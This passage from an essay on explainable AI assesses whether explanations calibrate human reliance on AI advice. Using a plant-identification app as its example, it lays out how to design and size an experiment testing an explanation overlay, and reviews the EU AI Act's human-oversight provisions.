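Some researchers think the average is small because the idea that explanations can calibrate trust is mistaken. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by 49 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list that idea among five false assumptions behind the field. They argue that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence rather than judging its content, so explanations increase reliance on wrong advice as well as right. They propose that experts test and certify an AI's performance instead. They compare this to paracetamol (acetaminophen), which doctors prescribe on the basis of clinical trials although nobody fully understands how it works.

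By "explanations" they mean only those added afterwards to a complex model to help its users, and they exclude models simple enough to understand directly. They also think that interactive safeguards could calibrate trust, for example by asking users why a recommendation might be wrong. This resembles the counter-explanations that Srinivasan and Thomason tested, with some success, on people whose trust was high.

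Afroogh and colleagues use evidence selectively. They cite Jabbour and colleagues' finding that clinicians' accuracy fell 9.1 points when they saw a biased model's predictions with explanations, but leave out that it fell 11.3 points when they saw the predictions alone. Certification also solves a different problem, because users cannot tell from a certificate, or from any other statement of overall accuracy, which answers to overrule.

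Others think many of the tests could not have succeeded. Fok and Weld hold that most of the explanations tested so far gave people no way to check the answer. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which says that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. A counterfactual might help someone explore what would change a loan decision but only slow down someone sorting comments quickly. If so, the same type of explanation would succeed in one study and fail in another, and its average effect would be close to zero. Koch describes research in which explanations that made clear how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own improved people's self-monitoring and delegation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the experiments they pooled may have been poorly designed for producing complementary performance.

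This reading fits the variation between studies better than the claim that explanations never work. The maze experiments, for example, clearly show that an easily checked explanation can reduce over-reliance. But this reading can be used to excuse any failure, because a researcher can always say that the explanation did not suit the task. Nor can the use of novices and artificial tasks fully explain the failures, since primary care providers in the skin-disease experiment did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

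A meta-analysis could test the two readings against each other. Raters who had not seen the results would first judge whether each study's explanations let participants check the answer or showed them where the AI tends to fail. If the critics are right, participants should be almost no better at telling right advice from wrong with explanations of either kind, or with any others. If the tests were at fault, the improvement should appear mainly in studies whose explanations did one of those two things. The analysis would require how often people in each study followed right advice and wrong advice, and many papers publish only one of those figures or neither.

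## What a sufficient test of one design would contain

A designer who wants to claim that a new overlay calibrates trust has to test that overlay, because an average over past experiments can't show whether it does. Much of the work comes before any hiker sees the overlay, because the designer must first make the claim specific enough to test and check that improvement is possible.

### Fixing the claim and the payoff

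The designer first fills in the blanks in the general claim. For the plant app, the claim might be that hikers without botanical training who see the leaf overlay accept fewer of the app's wrong answers about poison oak than hikers who see only the answer, without accepting materially fewer of its right ones. This claim is about reliance. To cover trust as well, the designer would ask hikers how many of the app's next 100 answers they expect to be right, and repeat the test with a version of the app deliberately made less accurate.

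The next step is to decide how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a hiker can either accept the app's answer or look the shrub up in a field guide, which takes a few minutes but always gives the right identification.

| | App is right | App is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker accepts the answer | 3 points | 0 points |
| Hiker looks the shrub up | 2 points | 2 points |

A hiker who looks up a shrub gains 2 points if the app is wrong and loses 1 point if it is right. The hiker should therefore accept any answer with more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

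Participants need to know these payoffs too. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. That participant would need to know the possible states of the world, the available actions, the scoring rule, and enough about how the displayed information relates to the truth. The paper also examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

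They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights, helped by an AI that predicts delays. People who see an explanation follow more of the wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But the participants never learned how often flights run late. They saw a figure for "the model's confidence in its prediction", which could mean the chance of being right about flights of this kind or the chance that this particular prediction is right. A model can be right about 90% of a group of flights and still be wrong about most of the delays it predicts. This information doesn't determine what a rational participant would have done, so the researchers can't conclude that participants relied too much on the AI.

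With random assignment, the difference between the two groups is still an effect of the explanation. The criticism applies to calling that effect a mistake, as a designer does when claiming that an overlay improves calibration.

For the plant app, the remedy is simple. The designer shows every participant the points table and pays them according to the points they earn. With a flat fee, a hiker who accepted everything the app said to finish early would look over-reliant, even though this is a sensible response to the pay. Each participant also practises on 15 shrubs and is told the correct answer for each. Hullman and colleagues accept labelled examples like these as a way to convey how often and where an AI errs. Participants get no feedback during the main test, because it would change their beliefs from one shrub to the next.

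### Checking that there is room to improve

Guo and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot group who do not see the explanation, so that researchers can choose one that supplies what people lack. Suppose that pilot hikers who see only the app's answers accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. In normal use the app is right 80% of the time, so their average score per shrub would be

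0.8 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.44.

The designer can compare this with other policies.

| Policy | Average points per shrub |
|---|---|
| Look up every shrub | 2.00 |
| Accept every answer | 2.40 |
| Pilot hikers | 2.44 |
| Accept on clear photographs, look up on blurry ones | 2.44 |
| Accept every right answer, look up every wrong one | 2.80 |

The fourth row uses the record from the earlier example, in which the app was right on 96% of clear photographs and 64% of blurry ones. A perfectly rational hiker who knew only how clear each photograph was would score no better than the pilot hikers do, so an explanation that conveyed only clarity would be a poor candidate for a test. The overlay has more potential if it shows when the app has analyzed the wrong plant.

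The last row is an upper limit that real hikers may never reach, because some of the app's mistakes can't be detected from the photograph or the overlay. A model that predicts the app's mistakes from what hikers can see, tested on new photographs, would give a closer estimate.

The pilot can also show that the task was badly chosen. If the hikers had looked up nearly every shrub and scored about 2.00, even an empty overlay could have raised their score by as much as 0.4 points by leading them to accept more answers. Guo and colleagues treat a gain larger than the full value of the information in the cases as a sign of poor task design, because telling people the base rates could have produced much of that gain.

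### The comparison groups

Five groups, assigned at random, can separate the main explanations for a good result.

| Group | What hikers see with the photograph | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Shows how often hikers misjudge the same shrubs unaided |
| Advice only | The app's answer | Gives the total effect of adding the overlay |
| Empty overlay | The answer and an overlay from another photograph | Shows whether the overlay's content matters |
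| Accuracy statement | The answer and the app's overall accuracy | Shows whether one line of text works as well |
| Real overlay | The answer and its own overlay | The design on trial |

Hikers without the app choose between trusting their own identification and using the field guide, for the same points. The other groups see the app's answer when users of the finished product would. Each group practises with its own display.

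The wrong answers should be real mistakes the app has made, drawn at random from a large pool so that different hikers see different ones. If everyone saw the same four, the result might depend on one shrub with an unusually revealing overlay. The right answers should be drawn the same way, and the designer shouldn't discard overlays that look bad.

Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and one of them could look impressive by luck. The designer can avoid this by fixing the order of comparisons in advance. The real overlay is compared first with the advice-only group, then with the empty overlay, and then with the accuracy statement. Formal testing stops at the first failure, and the designer can claim only the advantages shown before it. An overlay that beats the advice-only group but not the empty overlay may be worth having, but the designer has no evidence that hikers benefited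 from what it showed.

### What counts as success

Before collecting data, the designer publishes a time-stamped plan that specifies one main score, here the share of wrong answers that hikers accept. The plan also sets the rules for excluding participants and commits the designer to analysing everyone else in the group they were randomly assigned to.

The main score comes with a condition, because a warning that frightened hikers into looking everything up would also improve it. The overlay passes only if hikers accept fewer wrong answers and the designer can rule out a material drop in how many right answers they accept. What is material follows from the payoffs. If the overlay cuts acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, the largest drop for right answers that leaves hikers no worse off is

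10 × (0.2 × 2) / (0.8 × 1) = 5 points.

In normal use, 0.2 of answers are wrong and 0.8 are right. A look-up gains 2 points or wastes 1. If it gained and wasted equal amounts, the limit would be only 2.5 points, and a designer who had picked 5 as a round number could then approve an overlay that makes decisions worse.

A finding of "no significant drop" does not meet the condition. With 50 hikers per group, 11 right answers each and the correlation assumed below, an experiment would miss a real drop of 5 points about four times in five. The designer should instead look at the interval around the estimated change. The overlay passes if the 95% interval for wrong answers lies entirely below zero and the 90% interval for right answers lies entirely above −5. (The second interval is narrower because only a drop would count against the overlay, so the test is one-sided.)

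Suppose the overlay lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40% and leaves acceptance of right answers at 80%. The average score rises from 2.44 to 2.48. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses a scale that runs from the score of the best fixed policy (here 2.40) to the ideal score (here 2.80). The gain is 0.04 of that 0.40 range, or 10%. This would be a real improvement, but the average score would still be 0.32 below the ideal.

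If the overlay fails, the designer will want to know why. Hullman and colleagues separate four ways in which people fall short of the ideal: they start with wrong beliefs about how often the AI errs, miss information in the display, combine it badly with what they already believed, or choose poorly given their conclusions. Asking hikers how likely an answer is to be right helps to tell these apart. A hiker who says "50%" and accepts anyway has chosen poorly, because accepting is worthwhile only when the chance is above two in three. Payment for these estimates should follow a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty the best strategy. Stating a probability might make people more careful, so it would be safer to put the question to a separate random group.

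### How many people the test needs

Each hiker judges 15 shrubs, and the app is wrong about 4 of them and right about 11. The first calculation covers the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test, the number of judgements per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.10² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power. If every judgement came from a different person, 385 people would be enough. Four judgements from one hiker are less informative than four from different hikers, because some people accept nearly everything and others doubt nearly everything. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements, the designer has to multiply by

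1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6,

which gives 385 × 1.6 / 4 = 154 people per group.

The second calculation covers right answers, which hikers accept 80% of the time. To show with a one-sided 5% test that the rate drops by less than 5 points, if in truth it does not drop at all, each group needs

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.05² ≈ 791 judgements.

With 11 judgements per person, the multiplier is 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3, so the group needs 791 × 3 / 11 ≈ 216 people.

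| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants to show | Acceptance falls from 50% to 40% | Acceptance drops by less than 5 points |
| Judgements needed if independent | 385 | 791 |
| Judgements per person | 4 | 11 |
| Multiplier for correlation | 1.6 | 3 |
| People per group | 154 | 216 |

The reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants each. That is enough for the first result with two groups, but too few for the second.

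With 216 people per group, the overlay's chance of passing is about 91% for wrong answers and 80% for right answers, so its chance of passing on both is roughly 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%. About 250 people per group would raise that to 80%. The overlay would then pass if the observed fall were at least about 5.5 points for wrong answers and no more than about 2 points for right answers.

Longer sessions would save few people. If each hiker judged 30 shrubs instead of 15, the requirement for right answers would fall only from 216 to 188, because the extra judgements come from the same people. The assumptions matter much more:

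| Change in assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 360 |
| The overlay really costs 2 points on right answers | About 620 |
| Largest acceptable drop of 2.5 points | About 860 |
| An empty overlay already lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 45% | About 610 |

The first three rows concern right answers, and the last concerns the comparison between the real and empty overlays. A designer should use the pilot to estimate the correlation and the acceptance rates before choosing a number. Hullman and colleagues also suggest simulating the whole experiment in advance with idealised participants, to check that it could distinguish good use of the information from no use.

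### When errors are too common

In the test, the app is wrong about 27% of shrubs, close to the 20% in normal use. Many products make errors much less often. Research on visual search has found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A participant who encounters an error every few minutes has a reason to keep checking. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that some people who oversee AI, for example in autonomous vehicles, may have to stay vigilant for long periods.

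Frequent errors in the test could exaggerate or hide the benefit of explanations. They may make participants read explanations that they would ignore in daily use, which exaggerates the benefit. They may also make the advice-only group so suspicious that it catches most of the errors without explanations, which hides the benefit. Random assignment does not solve this, because all the groups share the unusual error rate and the effect of the overlay may depend on it. Reweighting the results to the real error rate corrects the average score, but it assumes that people treat each answer the same way however rare the errors are.

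A designer could check the assumption with a longer session in which the app is right about 49 shrubs and wrong about one, which appears late. Each hiker then judges only one wrong answer, so the session needs 385 people per group and about five times as many judgements as the main test. If the longer session is too expensive, the designer should at least state the error rate at which the overlay worked.

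### When the result stops applying

Passing a test is evidence only about the overlay, app version, kind of user and mix of mistakes tested. Langer and colleagues warn that results about human oversight may not transfer between contexts, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests or whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new one. A workable rule is to retest when a change affects what the overlay reveals, who reads it, or how serious a mistake would be.

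| Change | What may still hold | New test with people? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The result, if the overlay exposes mistakes as often as before | Only if a check on stored cases finds a difference |
| New type of mistake | The result for the old types | Yes |
| New users, such as botanists or children | What the overlay reveals about the app | Yes, because they may read it differently |
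| New task, such as judging whether a mushroom is edible | Very little | Yes, with new payoffs |
| New layout or timing | What the overlay reveals about the app | Yes, if people see the overlay at a different point |

The check on stored cases doesn't require a new experiment. Suppose that in the original test, the overlay visibly missed the leaf in 60% of the wrong answers, and that the whole benefit, a fall of 10 points overall, came from those cases. The fall in those cases was then about 17 points. If raters find that a new version's overlay misses the leaf in only 20% of its wrong answers, the expected benefit drops to about 3 points. The new model may be more accurate, but the old test no longer supports the claim about its overlay.

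Error types need the most care because they can change even when the app isn't updated. If the app starts to confuse poison oak with a similar vine, the overlay will highlight the right leaf and the answer will still be wrong. Hikers who learned to trust a well-placed overlay could then be worse off than if they had no overlay. The original report should list the types of mistake in the test and give the result for each, even if the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

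Medical researchers already have guidelines for recording such details. Under CONSORT-AI, reports of randomised trials should state the version of the AI, the expertise users needed and how the output contributed to decisions, and should describe any analysis of the system's errors. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in clinics and puts more emphasis on human factors, including how far users agreed with the system. Both are guidelines for reporting, so a study can follow either one completely and still find that the explanation made decisions worse.

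### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating explanation designs, through rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must state the accuracy level against which it tested the system. This test covers the system's answers, and the article does not mention testing whether anyone uses them appropriately.

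*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The article doesn't name a test of users' reliance, and a person can be aware of automation bias and still accept half of the system's wrong answers.

Neither article applies yet. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin on different dates, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these.

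| Rule | Applies from | Names a test of users' reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Article 50, on telling people about AI interactions and AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | No |

Article 50 is the only one of the three that applies in December 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* confirm. It covers a different kind of transparency, since telling hikers that they are dealing with an AI doesn't help them judge its answers. Most high-risk systems put on the market before Articles 13 and 14 start to apply will be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design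 changes.

Technical standards could still introduce a test. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The draft on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened to public comment until October 2026, has separate clauses on "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The clause on testing could turn a duty to inform people into a duty to find out what they do, but companies that follow a draft are not presumed to comply.

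Without such a standard, Langer and colleagues expect assessments to range from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that someone has told the overseer about automation bias and that a stop button exists. An experiment would measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Langer and colleagues worry that auditors using checklists may certify oversight that doesn't work, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is stricter. It defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harms rarer and less severe, and calls for ways to evaluate it.

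The AI Act would be difficult to enforce even with a test. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider may test an explanation on well-rested volunteers, while the deployer gives its staff 30 seconds per case. They share responsibility for the result, but only the deployer can test under those working conditions.

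### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Few design teams run experiments with 1,250 people, and requiring one for every tooltip would be unreasonable. Langer and colleagues add that such studies require money and expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that uncertainty about compliance may burden small businesses most.

For consumer products, recruitment costs less than the objection suggests. Spillner and colleagues paid each participant £3 to judge 15 cases. At that rate, five groups of 250 would cost £3,750 before bonuses and platform fees. Keeping only the advice-only, empty-overlay and real-overlay groups would reduce that to £2,250. Preparing the cases and checking their correct answers would probably cost more, but a team needs checked cases anyway to measure its product's accuracy.

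Testing professionals is harder, because nobody can recruit 250 radiologists per group for an ordinary product. Fewer are needed if each radiologist judges cases both with and without the explanation, because differences between radiologists then largely cancel out. Each should see different scans in the two conditions, or the same scans weeks apart, so that memory doesn't affect the result. Companies with similar products could also share a protocol and pool their data, which would give later meta-analyses comparable scores.

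The amount of evidence can depend on what a wrong decision costs and how easily people can undo it.

| Stakes | Example | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low and reversible | Naming garden flowers | Inspect overlays on about 100 right and wrong answers, and watch a few people use them |
| Moderate | Avoiding poison oak | The pilot, then an online experiment with three groups |
| High | Diagnosis, hiring or credit | All five groups with real users, a session with realistic error rates, and a randomised release |

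A company that runs a high-stakes system may already have to keep logs and monitor performance. In that case, a randomised release can be the cheapest way to find out whether a benefit lasts, provided that the company checks whether a sample of users' decisions were correct.

The early steps can also save money. Inspecting 100 overlays takes a day or two, and if they look the same on right and wrong answers, the designer can abandon the claim before paying participants. Langer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for regulators, who would start with a checklist and run an experiment where it gives no clear result.

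A team that lacks the resources for any of this testing can still release the overlay. It can tell users that the colours mark the parts of the photograph that most influenced the answer, provided that this is true, without promising that they will know when to believe the answer.
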